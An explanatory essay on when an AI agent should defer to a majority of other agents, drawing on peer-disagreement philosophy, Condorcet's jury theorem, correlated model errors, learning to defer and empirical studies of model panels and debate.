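# When should an AI defer to a consensus of other AI agents?

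## The question, and what "agreement" can mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task in several steps. Developers often run many agents at once, and an agent may learn what others have answered to the question it is working on. Sometimes the others agree with each other and disagree with it. How far should the agent change its answer, or its action? Philosophers call the human version of this problem peer disagreement, and rigorous work on it began only in the 21st century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). Engineers also face the problem, because they now routinely combine the answers of several models in the hope of getting a better one.

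Suppose one agent answers A to a yes-or-no question and seven others answer B. Each of the eight is right 70% of the time when it answers such questions alone, and there is no sign that the dissenter is better or worse informed than the rest. Should the dissenter now believe B? And if something depends on the answer, should it act on B?

Several common ways of running AI systems produce this situation. One is to put the same question to one model many times and take the most frequent answer. Each answer after the first is a *resample*. A developer can also ask several different models. A *panel* is a set of models or resamples whose separate answers the developer combines, usually by vote, and many panels now act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which model judges decide which of two responses is better and developers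 keep the example as training material for another model only if enough judges agree. In *multi-agent debate*, agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Other agents work as a team. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. If an agent on such a team thinks a flaw is real and its reviewers do not, it is in the dissenter's position.

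### Peers, consensus and deference

Here, an AI agent's *peer* is another AI agent about as likely to be right on the question. The encyclopedia entry on disagreement calls this a likelihood peer and distinguishes it from a conditional peer, someone you expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree. Two students with equal grades in mathematics, who were each right in 40% of their past disagreements (both were wrong in the other 20%), are peers in both senses. But someone very sure that the climate is warming might think a friend equally likely to judge the matter correctly, and still be 95% sure that the friend would be wrong if they disagreed.

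On a yes-or-no question, two agents with equal track records are conditional peers, unless one of them knows something special about the case. Questions that both get right count equally towards both records, so if the records are equal, the first agent must be right and the second wrong exactly as often as the reverse. When they disagree, each is therefore equally likely to be right, however many errors they have in common. If a second peer also disagrees with the first agent, equal track records are no longer enough to settle the odds.

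*Consensus* means that all or most of the agents consulted agree on one answer. Computer scientists also use the word for something weaker. For example, *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a game in which language-model agents had to settle on a common number, and none had a stake in which number it was. The case of the seven and the one differs because it has a right answer, which all the agents can miss.

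An agent *defers* when it adopts the others' answer in place of its own, and *updates* when it moves only part of the way toward their answer. An agent that was 70% confident in A and drops to 55% has updated, but it still answers A, so someone who sees only its final answer would notice no change.

*Conformity* is changing an answer because others gave a different one. It isn't a fault in itself, since the others may be right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) therefore scores models on both *resistance*, which is keeping a right answer when peers are wrong, and *receptivity*, which is accepting a right answer from peers after starting with a wrong one. If the peers in an experiment are always wrong, the experimenter cannot distinguish a model that weighs their answers from one that ignores them.

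### Agreement without shared errors

Frequent agreement among agents is often only a sign that they are good at finding the right answer, rather than a sign that they copy each other or have the same blind spots. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors. If one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second competent juror is more likely to think so too. Their opinions are correlated because both follow the facts. The useful notion of *independence* is therefore conditional on the truth, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, learning one agent's answer doesn't help you predict another's.

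Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the agents agree 58% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the general formula, which adds the product of the two accuracies to the product of the two error rates. If both agents are 95% accurate, they agree 90.5% of the time. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, uses this figure to argue that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

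*Correlated errors* are mistakes that agents make on the same questions more often than they would if they erred independently. A correlation of 0 means they share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and 1 means they always err together. The following example uses the same two agents, each still right 70% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
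|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 595 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 195 |
| They disagree | 420 | 210 |
| Chance that an answer they share is right | 84% | 75% |

The correlated pair agrees more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. An error correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 for models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta that were asked whether 1,189 real-world events had happened.

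### Where the seven answers came from

The report "seven agents say B" leaves out how they came to say it. They could have done so in three main ways, and an AI should respond differently to each.

The seven agents may be resamples of one model, differing only by chance in how the model composes each answer. A hundred more resamples would show what the model usually answers, but would add very little evidence about whether that answer is true. Copies of a model can also agree on questions that have no correct answer. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model and asked them to build a game, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop" because they shared a model.

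Different models answering separately may be a much better source, but their answers aren't necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against confusing the two. People who never speak to each other can still share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can push them towards the same error. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the weather as an example. If sunshine makes every juror lenient, one juror's vote of "innocent" is evidence of how another will vote, even when we already know whether the defendant is guilty. Kota's three models all read the same packet of up to ten web sources for each question, so a misleading packet could mislead all three. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the general mechanism as a hidden bias that is inactive on most questions. When something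 in a question activates it, many agents become more likely to give the same wrong answer with similar reasoning, and a vote can then return that answer even when a minority is right.

Finally, the seven may have read each other's answers. Kota also showed each of the same three models the anonymous verdicts and reasons of the other two and let it revise its own. On 154 of the 1,170 questions that both procedures covered, the group's verdict after discussion was the opposite of its verdict from separate votes. So six of the seven agents might have answered B only because they saw another agent's B. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes discounting an agent's vote if the agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages. That seems right as a rule of thumb, though perhaps too harsh on an agent that switched after checking a peer's argument and finding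 it sound.

When agents read each other's reasoning, it is also harder to say what the consensus is at a given moment. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes three agents whose current answers to a mathematical problem are 17, 17 and 13. Two-thirds of them agree, but they are still reading each other's reasoning, and that majority may be gone a round later. An agent may also say it agrees without changing the answer it would give, which is why *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) measures stated agreement separately from the agent's answer.

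Discussion lets agents exchange facts, which separate votes cannot do. This matters in a *hidden profile*, a group task in which the facts that all members share favour the wrong option and facts held by single members favour the right one. Psychologists devised the task for people, and Anthropic has since given it to groups of four agents. In such a task, a large majority for the wrong option is unsurprising before discussion, and the dissenter may be the only member who has seen a deciding fact.

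### What to believe and what to do

Once the dissenter has weighed all this and reached some level of confidence in B, it still has to decide what to do. The encyclopedia entry on disagreement illustrates the difference between judging and acting with a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. She can suspend judgment on which is better, but she can't avoid a choice about treatment, because while she deliberates she is not operating.

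Belief and action can differ even more when one mistake would do more damage than the other. Say the dissenter now thinks B is 80% likely. Acting on B when A is true would delete files that someone needed, which counts as ten units of damage. Acting on A when B is true would leave some clutter on the disk, which counts as one unit. The expected damage is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units from acting on B and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units from acting on A. The agent should therefore believe B but act on A until its confidence in B passes 10/11, or about 91%.

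Often an AI can also ask a person. In prediction markets, people bet on events and somebody must then rule on what happened. Kota proposes letting three models rule only when they all agree and are confident, and sending the remaining questions to people. Under that policy, the models would have ruled on 47% of the questions and been right on 97.87% of those. The policy determines when to act on the models' beliefs without changing those beliefs.

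### A rule for deferring, and the probability it needs

A branch of machine learning known as learning to defer studies when a program should hand a decision to someone else, usually a human expert. Its basic rule comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Write x for the case at hand, Y for the true answer and M for the expert's answer. If all mistakes cost the same, the program makes the fewest by deferring whenever

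P(M = Y | x) ≥ max P(Y = y | x), with the maximum taken over the possible answers y.

In words, a program should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on this case as the program's own best answer. This minimizes the chance of error, because each option's chance of error is one minus its chance of being right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that, with several experts, the comparison is with the most reliable of them on that case. When some mistakes are worse than others, as in the example of the deleted files, Mozannar and Sontag's more general version compares expected losses.

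An AI's estimate of how likely the others are to be right should apply to the current case at the current time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A program that relied on their average specificity would defer to them too rarely in the early morning and too often in the late morning.

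The rule needs one adjustment to fit the dissenter. Mozannar and Sontag's program decides whether to defer before it sees the expert's answer, whereas the dissenter has already seen seven answers. Those seven B's are evidence about A, so the dissenter's 70% confidence in A is out of date, and both probabilities have to take the B's into account. Since either A or B must be true, the two probabilities add up to one, so the agent should defer if B is more likely than not, given everything it knows, including how the seven came to agree.

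Stated this way, the rule assumes nothing about independence and is hard to dispute. The disagreement is over how to calculate the probability that the seven are right. In the three cases that follow, every agent has a 70% record, and A and B were equally plausible at the outset. If all eight answers are independent given the truth, the probability is above 99%. If six of the seven copied the seventh, the vote is effectively one agent against one, and the probability is 50%. If a flaw misled all seven but not the dissenter, the probability can be well below 50%.

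Four positions on the dissenter's problem have serious arguments behind them:

- Follow the majority: take the seven votes at or near face value, in the spirit of the jury theorem, Condorcet's result of 1785 that majorities of competent and independent voters outperform their members.
- Count only independent opinions: shrink the seven to their *effective number of votes*, meaning the number of independent votes that would carry as much information, and only then compare.
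- Judge the reasons: look at the facts and arguments behind A and B, and give the head count little weight wherever the agent can check them for itself.
- Treat agreement as information and never as permission: let the seven votes change what the agent believes, but deny that any number of agreeing agents can authorise an action that the agent had no authority to take.

Because the view about permission concerns action, its defenders can combine it with any of the other three.

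## The case for following the majority

According to their records, all eight agents are wrong 30% of the time. The dissenter has no sign that it is better informed than the seven that answered B, so its answer is no stronger evidence than any one of theirs. Favoring its own answer would be like trusting one thermometer over seven others of the same make because you looked at it first. The mathematics behind this argument dates from the 18th century.

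### Condorcet's theorem

The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, concerns an odd number n of voters who answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, and their votes are independent given the true answer. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, the majority of a panel of three or more is right more often than a single voter. P(n) then rises with each added pair of voters and approaches 1 as the panel grows.

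If seven agents are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 87.4% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly four are right (22.7%), exactly five (31.8%), exactly six (24.7%) and all seven (8.2%). *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems* (O'Leary, 2013) gives 78.4% for three agents, 83.7% for five and 90.1% for nine.

A short proof in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) shows why extra voters help. Two new voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. If each voter is independently right 70% of the time, the chance that both are wrong and overturn a correct majority is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, while the chance that both are right and correct a wrong one is 49%. Panels are right by one vote 2.3 times as often as they are wrong by one vote, but the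 new voters are 5.4 times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a correct one, so adding them makes the panel more accurate overall.

The same arithmetic shows that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. Seven voters who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 12.6% of the time, and nine such voters do so 9.9% of the time. At exactly 50%, a majority is no more accurate than one voter.

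An agent's record is an average over many questions, so an agent with a 70% record may do much worse than chance on a misleading question. Mixed difficulty is also one way that independence among advisers fails. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows how much this can lower a majority's accuracy. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time on every question, their majority is right on 94% of questions. If they are each right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the rest, their average is still 70%, but their majority is right on only 76%.

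A defender of the majority can reply that the dissenter needs some reason to think the question is one that most agents get wrong. A seven-to-one split doesn't provide that reason, because agents who are right 30% of the time split seven to one just as often as agents who are right 70% of the time.

### What seven votes against one are worth

The 87.4% figure applies before anyone has seen the votes, but the dissenter has seen them, and they are unusually lopsided. If B is true, the seven are right and the dissenter is wrong, and the probability of these votes is 0.7^7 × 0.3. If A is true, the seven are wrong and the dissenter is right, and the probability is 0.3^7 × 0.7. The ratio of the first probability to the second is (0.7/0.3)^6, or about 161. If A and B were equally plausible at the outset, B is now about 161 times as likely as A, a probability of 99.4%.

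In general, each vote for B multiplies the odds on B by p/(1 − p), and each vote for A divides them by the same number. After a net margin of d votes,

odds on B = prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^d.

Shteingart and colleagues use the logarithmic form of this formula to prove that siding with the majority makes the fewest errors when the voters are equally good and neither answer is more likely beforehand. The strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so a vote of seven to one is exactly as strong as 53 to 47. That margin of six already includes the dissenter's own vote, so the dissenter has no reason to give it extra weight.

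To justify holding out against its seven peers, the dissenter would need an accuracy above 99.7%, because its record would have to outweigh seven factors of 0.7/0.3. If all eight agents were instead 70% accurate, each would be alone against the other seven about 249 times in 10,000 questions of this kind, and it would be right on one or two of those occasions.

Prior plausibility changes the result less than one might expect. If B had only a 10% chance at the outset, the seven-to-one vote would still raise it to 94.7%. O'Leary's stricter rule is to use consensus only if an agent's accuracy and the answer's prior probability add up to more than one. Here they add up to 0.8, so the rule would reject the vote. The rule is correct for a single vote, but applying it to a whole panel counts the prior once for every agent instead of just once.

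### More than two options

When a question has several possible answers, wrong votes can scatter among them, which makes agreement much stronger evidence. Suppose there are four options, and each agent is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to choose any of the three wrong ones. Each wrong option then gets 10% of the votes, so each net vote multiplies the odds on B against A by seven instead of 2.3, and six net votes give odds above 100,000 to one. Agents also no longer need to be right more than half the time for their agreement to be good evidence. If they are right only 40% of the time, with their errors spread evenly, they choose the right option twice as often as any given wrong one, and a seven-to-one vote for B would still make it about 97% likely to be correct.

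All of this depends on the models' errors being spread across different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models the opposite tendency with a shared-misconception rate s, the probability that a model that errs gives the same popular wrong answer as other erring models. The chance that all M models agree on that answer is the chance that they all err multiplied by s^M. If s is one half and four models all err, they would agree on that answer only one time in 16. On a yes-or-no question, like the one the dissenter faces in the running example, there is only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the models agree whenever they all err.

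### Why good panels usually split

Sasahara and colleagues show that a competent panel can persistently disagree even though its majority is very reliable. They assume equally accurate, independent advisers and count a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side. Under these ideal conditions, a larger panel is more likely to be right and also more likely to be split. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits on about 61% of questions.

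As a panel grows, the probability of a split (anything short of near-unanimity) and the probability of a correct majority both approach certainty. Each added adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p, the accuracy of each adviser, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)). The two factors are equal at p = 0.8. Above 80% accuracy, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely as advisers are added. At 70%, this first happens with 14 advisers, when 95% of panels split and 94% have a correct majority.

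The following figures are for eight independent agents who are each right 70% of the time.

| Split | How often it occurs | Chance that the larger side is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| 7–1 | 19.9% | 99.4% |
| 6–2 | 30.6% | 96.7% |
| 5–3 | 30.1% | 84.5% |
| 4–4 | 13.6% | no larger side |

A lone dissenter turns up on a fifth of all questions, so its presence doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the panel, and it can't cite its own disagreement as a reason to dismiss the vote. A dissenter with allies has good reason to trust the majority less. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that when 14 advisers split eight to six, the majority is 84.5% likely to be right, the same as for five to three, because both margins are two votes. A member of the six should therefore still think the eight are probably right, but with less confidence. In the earlier example of the deleted files,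 the agent was to act on B only above 91% confidence, so a six-to-two vote would be enough but a five-to-three vote would not.

### Why the dissenter's own reasoning gets no extra weight

Someone who accepts the arithmetic might still think the dissenter's judgment should count for more than one vote, because the dissenter has worked through the reasons for A and they look sound.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should not favor your own judgment over that of someone you consider an equally good judge. Suppose you and such a person, a friend, watch a horse race and become equally confident that different horses won. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were the one who got it right, the disagreement would give you some evidence that you are the better judge. After a hundred such disagreements, you would think you had been right in about 70 of them and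 be almost certain that you were the better judge, without ever learning the result of a race. Elga calls this bootstrapping and finds it absurd, since comparing verdicts with your friend doesn't show who made the mistakes. You should therefore consider the two of you equally likely to be right.

This is the *equal weight view*. In Elga's exact formulation, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to your being right if a disagreement like this one arose. "Before" means setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question while keeping what else you know about the adviser and the circumstances, so it need not refer to an earlier time. For example, if you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you may favour your own verdict on a hot day.

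On this view, an agent should give its peers' answer the probability it would have given beforehand to their being right in such a disagreement. Despite the view's name, this is different from averaging. In the running example, seven agents give B a probability of 70% and one gives it 30%, which averages to 65%. But if the lone agent had considered beforehand a case where seven independent peers all opposed it, it would have given them a 99.4% probability of being right. The average is too low because it ignores how unlikely seven independent agents are to make the same mistake.

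Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records work out each diner's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither is tired, drunk or unusually confident. Christensen thinks each should give the two answers roughly equal credence. The first friend shouldn't favor $43 just because the calculation behind it seems convincing. Before starting, that friend already expected to have a convincing calculation in any case of disagreement, and still considered both friends equally likely to be wrong. The same applies to an AI agent's record, because the 30% of questions it got wrong include those on which its reasoning looked good.

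Christensen requires you to assess the possible explanations of a disagreement without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. To the extent that your having made a mistake explains the disagreement as well as the other person's having made one, you should move towards their view. This requirement rules out the argument "the answer is A, they answered B, so they made the mistake", which would let anyone dismiss any number of peers.

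A dissenter may sometimes hold its ground. Suppose the friend calculates a share of the bill as $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen would stay with $43, because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. Similarly, an agent that ran a program to get its answer could discount peers that it knew had only estimated. High confidence alone doesn't justify discounting a peer. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which a ticket wins if the three numbers on it add up to the winning number. He adds up the numbers on his friend's ticket and is almost certain that she has lost. She adds them up and says she has won. His confidence should fall a lot, because he is as likely as she is to have made a mistake in the addition.

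### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result that seems to strengthen the case for deference further. It concerns two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them perfectly by Bayes' rule on whatever private evidence each receives. If their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two never reveal their evidence.

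The running example satisfies these assumptions if all eight agents begin at even odds, know that everyone has a 70% record, treat the eight as independent, and honestly announce their confidence. Each can then work out which answer the others' evidence supports, and after one round all eight, including the dissenter, give B a probability of 99.4%.

But Aumann's theorem rests on demanding assumptions. A shared prior includes a shared view of how reliable the agents are and how correlated their errors are, which is often what is in dispute. Language models also aren't perfect Bayesian reasoners. If they were, two resamples given the same prompt would have the same evidence and would never disagree. Nor does the theorem favour majorities as such. It shows that ideal reasoners who know each other's opinions can't keep disagreeing, but not who should change their mind or by how much. If the dissenter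 had announced 99.99% confidence in A, and the others had known it was well calibrated, they would have had to switch to A.

### The charge of spinelessness

Critics of the equal weight view object that it would leave people without convictions. Intelligent and well-informed people disagree about nearly every hard question in politics, philosophy and science. If each of their opinions deserves as much weight as your own, it seems you would have to suspend judgment on all of these questions. Elga considers this objection together with a related one about self-trust, which is that your own careful thought should count for more than a hundredth of the total even if you have 99 peers.

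Elga accepts the consequence for self-trust. If 99 people you consider your equals in arithmetic have independently reached one answer and you have reached another, you should become extremely confident in theirs. He attributes this to Condorcet's effect and says that one should learn to live with the oddness. Independence is essential here, and Elga notes that a full treatment would have to consider how independently the peers reached their conclusions.

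On controversial questions, he replies that people who disagree deeply seldom count each other as peers in the first place. Ann and Beth are friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, what rights are and when it is permissible to withhold treatment. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of these connected matters, so she has no reason to consider Beth as likely as herself to be right about abortion. If Ann also sets those matters aside, too little of her outlook remains for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's judgment. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require her to suspend judgment about abortion.

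This reply avoids spinelessness, but it allows people to discount exactly those who disagree with them most, and the rule will never bring together two camps that do so. Elga answers that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments, and that smaller disagreements would still move us far more than they do now. For AI agents, the reply works best on questions with checkable answers, where measured records can establish who is a peer. But it is least needed there, because deferring to a large independent majority on such questions is no more spineless than trusting a calculator. On moral or political questions no such record exists, and the equal weight view gives an agent little guidance about whom to treat as a peer.

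If every agent expects to defer, none has much reason to think hard, and a vote among agents that haven't thought is worthless. A defender of the majority can answer this practical worry by separating an agent's vote from its final belief. Each agent should work out and record its own answer before it sees the others, and defer only afterwards. Its honest first answer remains useful to the panel even when it is outvoted.

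### Votes across models in practice

Voting became common with language models through self-consistency (2023), which takes a vote among repeated samples from one model. *Tracing the Light of Thought* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as highly effective, except on hard problems where most of the samples are wrong. More recently, researchers have studied whether voting works better among different models.

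Liu tested this on seven sets of questions. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Each model on a panel of four (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen itself) then solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or the other models' work. Liu selected the candidate whose answer most of the panel had also reached, and compared this method with taking the most frequent answer among the twelve and with having a single model score each candidate from 0 to 10.

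| Question set | Number of questions | Most frequent of the twelve | Single-model scoring | Panel of four | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
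| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The panel scored highest on every set, including two easier ones on which all the methods scored above 93%. The most striking gain, on AIME 2024, is a difference of six questions out of 30. The seven-point gain on OlympiadBench is better evidence because that set is much larger. The gain on GPQA was not statistically significant, but it was larger and significant when DeepSeek wrote the candidates.

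Part of the advantage might come from adding stronger models to Qwen. To check this, Liu compared mixed panels with panels of repeated samples from one model, averaged over the same four models so that individual accuracy matched. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference was only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA, so the benefit of mixing models varies widely by benchmark. Liu also concedes that a vote doesn't beat the best member when the members differ greatly in strength. Dropping either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's score on AIME 2024 from 70% to 77%.

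*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026), a smaller study, illustrates the problem of polling models of unequal ability. Kallem put questions in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to three small open models. A plain majority vote was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model for each subject. Kallem then used questions with known answers to train a separate program to judge which response to trust, based on how similar the responses were, how well each model had done before and how good its reasoning looked. This program was right 60.3% of the time. Removing the measures of agreement from a simpler version of the program lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points, more than removing any other kind of information. Agreement was therefore useful evidence even though the plain majority vote did poorly.

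However, two details in the study are reasons for caution. Kallem reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817, and describes a case in which two truthful models were outnumbered, which is impossible on a panel of three.

*Beyond Self-Checking* also reports a gain from combining models, though not by voting. Nine frontier models checked each other's answers to very difficult exam questions, and the system assembled new solutions from the sound parts. It scored 52.15%, 7.41 points above the best single model. Because the system could build a right answer from responses that were all wrong, its success supports pooling what agents know, but only indirectly supports siding with the majority.

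The results on complete agreement are the most relevant to a dissenter. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all four of Liu's models gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and they were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA they agreed on only 26 of the 198 questions and were right on 20 of them. Liu found that two of the six failures were grading errors, in which the models' answer was correct but in an unexpected format. In the other four, the models had made the same assumption or omission. In one, for instance, they all gave an amount of energy per mole when the question called for it per gram, so a fifth model that converted the units would have been right to disagree with them.

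## The case for counting only independent opinions

The 99.4% figure for seven votes against one comes from multiplying the odds by 0.7/0.3 for every vote in the margin. That works only if each answer is independent evidence. When Liu's four models all gave an energy per mole instead of per gram, their four votes reflected a single mistake. People who want to count only independent opinions still use Condorcet's arithmetic, but they first ask how many independent opinions there are.

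Philosophers on opposing sides of the peer disagreement debate accept some version of this idea. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) quotes Elga, who thinks a further opinion should move you only to the extent that you count it as independent of those you have already considered. Thomas Kelly, on the other side of the debate, agrees that the number of people who share an opinion matters little unless they reached it independently. It is harder to say which kind of independence matters and how much you lose without it.

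### Goldman's test

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but once you know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers share it gives you no more evidence. A good record therefore isn't enough reason to count an opinion separately.

Goldman shows this with likelihoods. Suppose peer X answers B and peer Y also answers B. Together, the two answers multiply the odds on B by

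[P(X answers B | B is true) / P(X answers B | B is false)] × [P(Y answers B | X answers B, B is true) / P(Y answers B | X answers B, B is false)].

The first bracket measures how much X's answer alone supports B, and the second measures what Y's agreement adds. Y's agreement supports B only if the second bracket is greater than one, meaning Y was more likely to agree with X if X was right than if X was wrong. The table below applies this test to two peers who are each right 70% of the time, except in the second row, where Y's own accuracy is lower.

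| How Y relates to X | Y agrees if X is right | Y agrees if X is wrong | Y multiplies the odds by | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X every time | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% |
| Agrees 80% of the time, whatever the truth | 80% | 80% | 1 | 70% |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 85% | 65% | 1.3 | 75% |
| Independent errors | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 84% |

In the second row, Y sometimes disagrees with X, so you can't predict Y's answer with certainty, but the disagreements are unrelated to the truth. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

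Y can pass the test in two ways. One is to bypass X, as a second eyewitness or a separate experiment does. The other is to start from X's reasons, look for flaws X never considered, and agree only after finding that none holds up. In both cases, if X had made a mistake, Y might have avoided it.

Goldman still allows that if nearly all experts agree, and each is somewhat reliable and somewhat autonomous, a layperson may be right to side with them. He is more doubtful when the numbers are closer, because a smaller group can then outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less interdependent. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists just because there were more creationists.

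The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when we know nothing about how peers reached their answers, we should presume they are independent until we have evidence against it. Goldman replied that this presumption is unsafe because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. It looks even less safe for language models, which share training data, habits picked up in later training and, often, a prompt, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* points out.

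### What a correlated vote is worth

For a whole panel it is convenient to have one number, and the effective number of votes provides it. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score then has variance p(1 − p), where p is the voter's accuracy. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the average of n scores has variance

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The second bracket appears because each voter's score also varies together with the scores of the n − 1 others. The average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. The two averages are equally precise when

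m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore worth 9/4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of votes is worth more than 2.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, near the middle of the range Kota found for three models ruling on real-world events, seven votes are worth about 1.5 independent votes and the limit is about 1.7.

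By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.4 makes the seven votes for B in the running example equivalent to 2.1 independent votes. Subtracting the dissenter's vote leaves a margin of about 1.1, so B is 71% likely by the odds formula from Condorcet's model, instead of 99.4%. The dissenter should still switch to B, but with about as much confidence as it originally had in A.

The calculation is only rough because panels with similar correlations can behave very differently. In a standard model from the voting literature, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgment. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². This is because two votes are linked only if both voters copy the leader, which happens with probability π², and then the votes are identical.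 For AI agents, the leader could be a popular web page.

Now suppose that everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is still right with probability 0.7 × (1 − π), which is above one half only if π is below 2/7, or about 0.29. Below that threshold, the majority of a large enough panel is almost always right, even when the leader is wrong. Above it, the majority of a large panel almost always repeats the leader's answer, so it is right about 70% of the time, like any single voter. Yet at π = 0.5 the correlation is only 0.25, and by the formula for the effective number, a large panel is worth four votes. The formula correctly describes how much the average score fluctuates, but not how often the majority is wrong.

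A majority can even be right less often than its individual members. If voters copy a leader half the time, and the leader is right only half the time, each voter can be right 60% of the time overall while the majority of a very large group is right only 50% of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that philosophers have argued about this possibility without estimating how much damage dependence does, and uses jury theorems to try to estimate it.

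### Why a larger panel stops helping

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which no agent copies anyone. Each agent has a score on each question:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

W is the same for all agents on that question, while ε is separate for each agent. You can think of W as how misleading the question is for agents of this kind. Both W and ε follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores. An agent is right if its score is below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it is right with probability p overall.

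In a very large panel the private parts cancel out. More than half of the agents are right if √ρ × W is below Φ⁻¹(p), and more than half are wrong if it is above. The majority's error rate therefore never falls below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

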